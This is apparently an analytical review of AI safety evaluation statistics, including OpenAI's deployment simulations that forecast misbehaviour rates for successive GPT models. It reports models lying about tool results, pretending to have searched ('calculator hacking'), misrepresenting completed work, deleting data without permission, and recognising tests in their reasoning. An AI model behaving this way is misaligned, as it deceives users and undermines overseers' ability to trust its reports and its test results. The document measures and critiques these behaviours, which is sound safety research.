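How a developer should combine old scores into one also depends on how those scores correlate. An equal-weight average leaves fewer coefficients to estimate, which helps when there are few models, but averaging HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard as published cancels out much of what they share. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raises the average correlation among the three from −0.18 to 0.78. The average is then a good measure of strictness, and greater strictness might predict fewer harmful answers but more needless refusals.

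Desai and colleagues found even less agreement. They grouped benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure and compared how they ranked 53 models. Benchmarks of refusal, bias or unsafe-content detection often had correlations near or below zero with others in their own group. In a separate analysis of individual questions, they compared predictions that used a separate ability for each benchmark in a pair with predictions that used one ability for both. Using separate abilities raised the AUROC by 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label and by 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label.

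A new evaluation that has a low correlation with the battery may add predictive value, but a column of random numbers would have a low correlation too. Suppose the battery correlates at 0.6 with the outcome and at only 0.1 with the new evaluation. The formula for two predictors then gives a gain in R² of 0.20 if the new evaluation correlates at 0.5 with the outcome, 0.06 if it correlates at 0.3, and 0.004 if it doesn't correlate with the outcome at all. A developer can't determine which of these cases applies from the correlations between benchmarks.

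Noise can also make correlations low, but it probably doesn't explain the disagreement that Wang and colleagues found, because the three benchmarks they compared had reliabilities of at least 0.96 when they split the questions in half. (Splitting the questions can't reveal variation between repeated runs.)

Benchmarks on the same subject can also rank models differently because their formats differ. In Desai and colleagues' data, the rankings from a multiple-choice version of a refusal benchmark were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with written answers. A new evaluation in an unusual format may therefore rank models differently from existing tests because of its format alone, and this difference would help predict failures only if the format resembled real use.

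A test sometimes measures something other than what its name suggests. DecodingTrust-Fair, a bias benchmark, asks models to guess from a person's attributes whether they earn more than $50,000, and penalises different predictions for different groups. Its rankings were more closely related to those of knowledge benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model which knows more about real inequality may predict larger gaps between groups and so score worse. Such a benchmark might correlate weakly with the bias scores in a battery yet add nothing once the battery includes a knowledge test.

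The only way to find out whether a new evaluation adds to an existing battery is to collect an outcome for every model. Shorter evaluations could free some of the budget for this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose each question based on a model's previous answers. With about ten questions, their model rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The check used held-out models, but they came from the same pool as the others, so the questions may be less informative for later generations.

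### A good example of reporting

A study of translated tests comes closer to answering the third question, whether a score improves on a baseline. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues examined machine translations of MMLU, which developers often use to test models in languages other than English. Their outcomes were scores on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages, such as Swedish university entrance exams. For 29 models, they fitted two regressions:

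- baseline: native score on log(model size) and reading comprehension in that language
- extended: the same, plus the score on translated MMLU

They did this for seven native tests and applied the same rules to each. They called a gain robust if it was statistically significant on an F-test, the bootstrap interval for the translated score's coefficient excluded zero, and the coefficient stayed positive and significant in all 17 refits that each left out one model family. They called a gain marginal if it passed the F-test but failed either of the other conditions.

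The table adds a column showing the average gain in R² from adding a predictor made of random numbers. With 29 models and two baseline predictors, this gain is (1 − R² of the baseline) / 26. Rank agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two tests rank all the models in the same order.

| Native test | Rank agreement with translated MMLU | R² of baseline | Gain | Gain from random numbers | Verdict |
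|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 0.856 | 0.128 | 0.006 | Robust |
| Lithuanian exams | 0.87 | 0.890 | 0.076 | 0.004 | Robust |
| Norwegian quiz | 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.041 | 0.003 | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 0.954 | 0.024 | 0.002 | Robust |
| Estonian questions from a multilingual collection | 0.72 | 0.818 | 0.059 | 0.007 | Marginal |
| Danish citizenship test | 0.82 | 0.951 | 0.009 | 0.002 | Marginal |
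| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 0.353 | 0.035 | 0.025 | No evidence |

Rank agreement would have been a poor guide to added value. It was nearly the same for the Swedish and Estonian exams (0.89 and 0.88), but the gain was five times as large for the Swedish exams. Model size and reading comprehension already predicted 95% of the variance in the Estonian exam scores, so little was left to add.

The size of a gain can also be misleading. Adding the facts about Sweden produced a larger gain than adding the Estonian exams, but its p-value was 0.242. So much variance was unexplained that random numbers would have added 0.025 on average, most of the observed 0.035. Because in-sample gains can't be negative, Thellmann and colleagues rely on the bootstrap interval for the coefficient, which can be positive or negative, instead of the interval for the gain.

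The refits show which results depend on a few related models. For the Danish test, the translated score was no longer significant without the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models. The marginal Estonian result also lost significance without Qwen. Requiring significance in all 17 refits is strict because each refit has fewer models.

Thellmann and colleagues also checked whether a better baseline would remove the gains. Model size is only a rough measure of capability, so the gains from translated MMLU might have reflected general knowledge. When they added each model's score on the original English questions to the baseline, six of the seven gains remained significant. For facts about Sweden, the F-test still found no significant gain (p = 0.092), but the bootstrap interval for the coefficient now excluded zero, so with 29 models the choice of statistical test can decide the result. The Swedish facts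 benchmark was also the only one with written answers, so its weak relationship with translated MMLU may come from its format instead of its subject.

A study of a new safety evaluation could copy this design, with capability, release date and the existing safety scores as the baseline. It should also measure the gain on models not used to fit the regressions, which Thellmann and colleagues did not do. This would take little extra work, because the analyst can use each refit of the two regressions to predict the outcomes of the family it leaves out.

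## Do new evaluations improve forecasts of misbehaviour after release?

Most of the comparisons between whole models used other test scores as outcomes. Developers mainly want to know how often a model will misbehave after release, and few studies have measured that. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did, by comparing forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the rates they later found in real ChatGPT traffic.

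### Replaying old conversations

In the deployment simulation, the new model writes the next reply in conversations drawn at random from recent traffic. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags in each category is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real traffic.

For GPT-5.4, the replayed conversations came from users of GPT-5.2. The outcome was measured in about 700,000 conversations from one to three weeks after release. Eleven categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine cover misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. The real rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

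Replayed conversations are also hard to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of traditional evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

The two baselines were the no-change forecast, which reuses the previous model's rates, and an older evaluation called Challenging Prompts, made up of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before. Failure rates on such prompts are far higher than in ordinary use, so Williams and colleagues converted them by fitting a line for each category:

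log(rate in use) = α · log(failure rate on the evaluation) + β

They fitted α and β to just three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The older evaluation covers only nine of the 20 categories.

### The nine-category test

Let r be the share of real replies that the grader flagged in a category, and p the forecast. The log loss per reply is

L(p) = −[r · log p + (1 − r) · log(1 − p)]

For each category, the test uses the simulation's loss minus the baseline's loss, so a negative difference favours the simulation. If b is the baseline's forecast and failures are rare, the difference is approximately

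r · log(b / p) + p − b

For harassment, this gives 63.4 × log(47.6 / 36.5) + 36.5 − 47.6, or about 5.7 per 100,000. The older evaluation did better there. These are the published figures for all nine categories, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Real rate | Simulation | Older evaluation | Difference in log loss (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | +5.72 |
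| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | +0.26 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | +0.105 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | −0.935 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | −1.46 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | −5.21 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | −11.8 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | −20.7 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | −20.9 |

The sign-flip test counts how many of the 512 sign patterns favour the simulation at least as much as the observed one. A pattern qualifies if its positive differences add up to no more than 6.085, the sum of the observed positive differences (5.72 + 0.26 + 0.105).

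Sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism each exceed 6.085 alone, so all three have to stay negative. That leaves six categories:

| Positive sign for | What the other four categories can do | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither hate nor harassment | Any combination of signs, because they add up to only 2.76 | 16 |
| Hate only | Up to 0.875 positive, so only violence and self-harm can be positive | 4 |
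| Harassment only | Up to 0.365 positive, so again only violence and self-harm | 4 |
| Both | Nothing, because hate and harassment already add up to 10.93 | 0 |

The total is 24, and 24/512 = 0.047.

This result depends heavily on two categories in which the converted evaluation did very badly. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the older evaluation's prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line gave a rate of 0.7 when the real one was 11.4. For sexual content, the three earlier models happened to misbehave less in use when they failed the evaluation more, so the fitted line slopes the wrong way and a worse evaluation score led to a lower forecast. The differences for these two categories are negative in all 24 patterns, so without these categories the p-value would be 24/128, or 0.19.

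The simulation gave the better forecast in six of nine categories, so a test that only counted wins would give a p-value of 0.25. The result is still significant if log loss is replaced by the ratio between the forecast and real rates, which gives a p-value of about 0.04.

### Three versions of the result

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and their analysis in advance, then revised both. The win counts come from an earlier version of their paper.

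| Version | Wins over older evaluation | p-value | Wins over previous rates | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 7 of 9 | 0.135 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, after improving the simulation | 8 of 9 | 0.006 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 |
| Same forecasts, corrected baselines | 6 of 9 | 0.047 | 11 of 20 | 0.66 |

The April forecasts came after GPT-5.4's release, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The improvements didn't bring every forecast closer to the real rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, implies a harassment rate of about 47 per 100,000, which is closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the April forecast of 36.5.

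After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found a mistake in how they had calculated the older evaluation's forecasts. Correcting it made that baseline stronger and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. They therefore don't call the final result confirmatory, even though the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value keeps its usual meaning only if the analyst would have done the same analysis whatever the data looked like. It is reassuring that the correction weakened the evidence for their own method, but they might have looked less hard for mistakes if the first result had been disappointing.

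The other correction was to a single mistyped number. The team had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 322.3, so the mistake made the no-change forecast, which assumes the previous rate will continue, look much less accurate in that category than it was. Fixing the number accounts for almost all of the change in the average result, which had favoured the simulation and now slightly favours the no-change forecast.

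### The previous model's rates are hard to beat

In the comparison with the previous model's rates, log loss gives common failures more weight, since being wrong by a factor of two costs ten times as much in a category that is ten times as common. Three of the 20 categories therefore make up about 80% of the total size of the differences:

| Category | Real rate | Simulation | Previous rate | Difference in log loss (× 10⁻⁵) |
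|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | +99.6 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | −97.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | +57.0 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. If we measure errors as ratios instead, the two methods are almost tied, with a geometric mean error of a factor of about 1.75 for the simulation and 1.80 for the previous rates.

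Assuming that the previous rates would not change gave much more accurate forecasts than the older evaluation did in the nine categories that both cover. So the simulation's only significant improvement was over the weaker baseline, which a developer with access to its own traffic would have little reason to use for forecasting rates.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered most, in the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It forecast more accurately than the previous rates in eight of those 11 categories, compared with three of the other nine. But this split favours the simulation, because the first group contains only categories where the previous rates were wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more, and any reasonable rival would tend to beat them there. A developer also can't know before release which categories belong in that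 group.

Predicting the direction of change is a fairer test, since a no-change forecast can't do it. Over three releases, the nine disallowed-content categories produced 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted 12 of the directions correctly, and the older evaluation predicted seven. Three of the older evaluation's six misses were in extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the evaluation couldn't predict a direction. For GPT-5.4 alone, with small changes included, both methods predicted seven of nine directions correctly.

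Much of the simulation's error seems fixable. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4 and compared the result with what had happened, which isolates errors caused by the simulation software. They estimate that with perfect software the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, rather than the actual 21, which was for calculator hacking. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed this.

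### Nine categories from one release

The sign-flip test treats the nine categories as independent, but they share a model, a set of users, a grader and simulation software. The differences might tend to go the same way within four groups: the two kinds of sexual content, the two kinds of wrongdoing, violence with self-harm, and hate with harassment and extremism. The group totals are −21.8, −22.2, +0.4 and −11.3. If signs are flipped by group, two of the 16 possible patterns, including the real one, are at least as favourable as the real one, so the p-value is 0.125. Other groupings are possible, and nobody has measured how strongly the categories' errors are related.

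Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome can also hide the grader's errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a poor score on hateful content that turned out to come from requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's policies allow. If a grader makes that kind of mistake on both simulated and real traffic, the forecast will match the recorded rate even though both are wrong.

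Even if the nine categories were independent, they would only be evidence about GPT-5.4. Whether the simulation will beat a baseline for the next model depends on how its errors vary between releases, which can't be estimated from one release.

### What does the simulation add to the previous rates?

None of these comparisons shows what the simulation adds to the previous rates. The direct way to find out is to fit two regressions to past releases, with one row per category and release:

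- baseline: log(real rate) = a + b · log(previous rate)
- extended: log(real rate) = a + b · log(previous rate) + c · log(simulated rate)

The developer then uses both to forecast a new release and compares their log losses.

There are few releases to test on. Before GPT-5.4, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had both a simulated rate and a predecessor's rate. With 20 categories each, they give 40 rows, but a fault in the simulation of either model could distort c badly. GPT-5.4 makes three releases, so the developer could leave out each one in turn. A test that flips the sign of each release's total couldn't give a p-value below 1/8 with three releases, and would need five to get below 0.05.

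Fixing the weights in advance avoids having to learn them. The simplest choice is the average of the two forecasts. Another is to multiply the previous real rate by the change that the simulation predicts:

forecast = previous real rate × (simulated rate of new model / simulated rate of old model)

If the simulation understates a behaviour by the same factor for both models, the error cancels in the ratio of their simulated rates. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate for GPT-5.2 was 56.0. The formula gives 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 = 54.4 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to its real rate of 63.4 than the simulated 36.5 was.

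The published rates are enough to try both. The table shows how much each forecast's log loss exceeded that of a perfect forecast, added up over categories. (Williams and colleagues give the old model's simulated rates for only nine categories.)

| Forecast | Excess log loss, nine categories (× 10⁻⁵) | Excess log loss, 20 categories (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Older evaluation | 72 | – |
| Previous rates | 20 | 171 |
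| Simulation | 17 | 235 |
| Average of previous rates and simulation | 16 | 123 |
| Previous rates × simulated change | 10 | – |

Across 20 categories, the simulation alone forecasts worse than the previous rates, but averaging the two removes more than a quarter of the previous rates' excess loss. In the nine categories, scaling the previous rates by the simulated change halves their excess loss.

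Neither gain is close to significant, with sign-flip p-values of about 0.4 for the average and 0.2 for the scaled forecast. The average's gain comes from one category, lying about tools, where the previous rate was far too low and the simulation was nearly right. Without that category, the average is worse than the previous rates. Both forecasts were also calculated after the outcomes were known. Still, the scaled forecast looks like the best candidate to register for the next release, because it has no weights to fit and there is a good reason to expect it to work.

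Both baselines could also use more recent data. The sample of GPT-5.2's traffic ended on 31 January, more than a month before GPT-5.4 came out. Williams and colleagues found that a category's rate often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. Rates from the last weeks before release might therefore give better forecasts, as might a simulation that replays conversations from those weeks.

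### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real traffic.

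The forecasts were rougher, and Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations, across three of the models. Forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time. They were least accurate for the six categories most connected with tool use and longer tasks, where Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains hardly any conversations of that kind.

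Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models within each of 18 categories, once by WildChat rate and once by real rate. The average rank correlation was 0.57 (p = 0.00002). Five models can be ordered in only 120 ways, so a test that reordered them identically in every category couldn't give a p-value below 1/120, or about 0.008. The published test must therefore have treated the categories as independent. If one model generally behaves worse than the rest, many of the 18 correlations will rise together, and the published p-value is too low.

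Neither study tested whether WildChat adds predictive value beyond the previous model's rates. That is the relevant question for OpenAI, but an outside auditor usually doesn't have those rates, so even a rough forecast may be an improvement.

WildChat may add less to evaluations that auditors already use. For 11 models from several companies, the ranking by WildChat misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. Rankings this similar can't add much to each other when predicting which models will fail most. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly reflect the models' general quality and safety.

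### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has kept publishing simulated rates, but checking them has been difficult. It released forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, calling the method experimental and warning of significant biases. OpenAI later said in the system card for GPT-5.6, the next model, that it had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping an unchanged copy of the grader and sampling software until the real rates are known.

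OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of the old model, as in the scaled forecast above. It predicted about 30% fewer cases of misrepresenting completed work and 10% fewer of concealing uncertainty. The simulation's median error for GPT-5.5 was a factor of 1.5, so a 10% change is credible only if nearly all of that error cancels between the two models. OpenAI also used a significance threshold of 0.1 without correcting for multiple comparisons. With 20 categories and no real changes, up to two would be expected to appear significant by chance.

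One forecast was checked against real use. OpenAI replayed its own employees' coding sessions in a simulation and predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase similar in size to the one predicted. However, some of the replayed sessions came from a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation already reflected how people were using the new model. A forecast made entirely from GPT-5.5's sessions would have been a harder test.

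Evaluations built from past failures might also improve forecasts. OpenAI says that when it improved its models' performance on evaluations derived from real incidents, the models also behaved more safely in use. This is encouraging, but models can improve on many measures at once, so it doesn't show that these evaluations would improve a forecast based on the previous rates.

The largest recent forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On 54,218 replayed coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's replies as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance if the tasks are unrelated. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra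 still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The gap therefore doesn't come only from those tasks, though a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.
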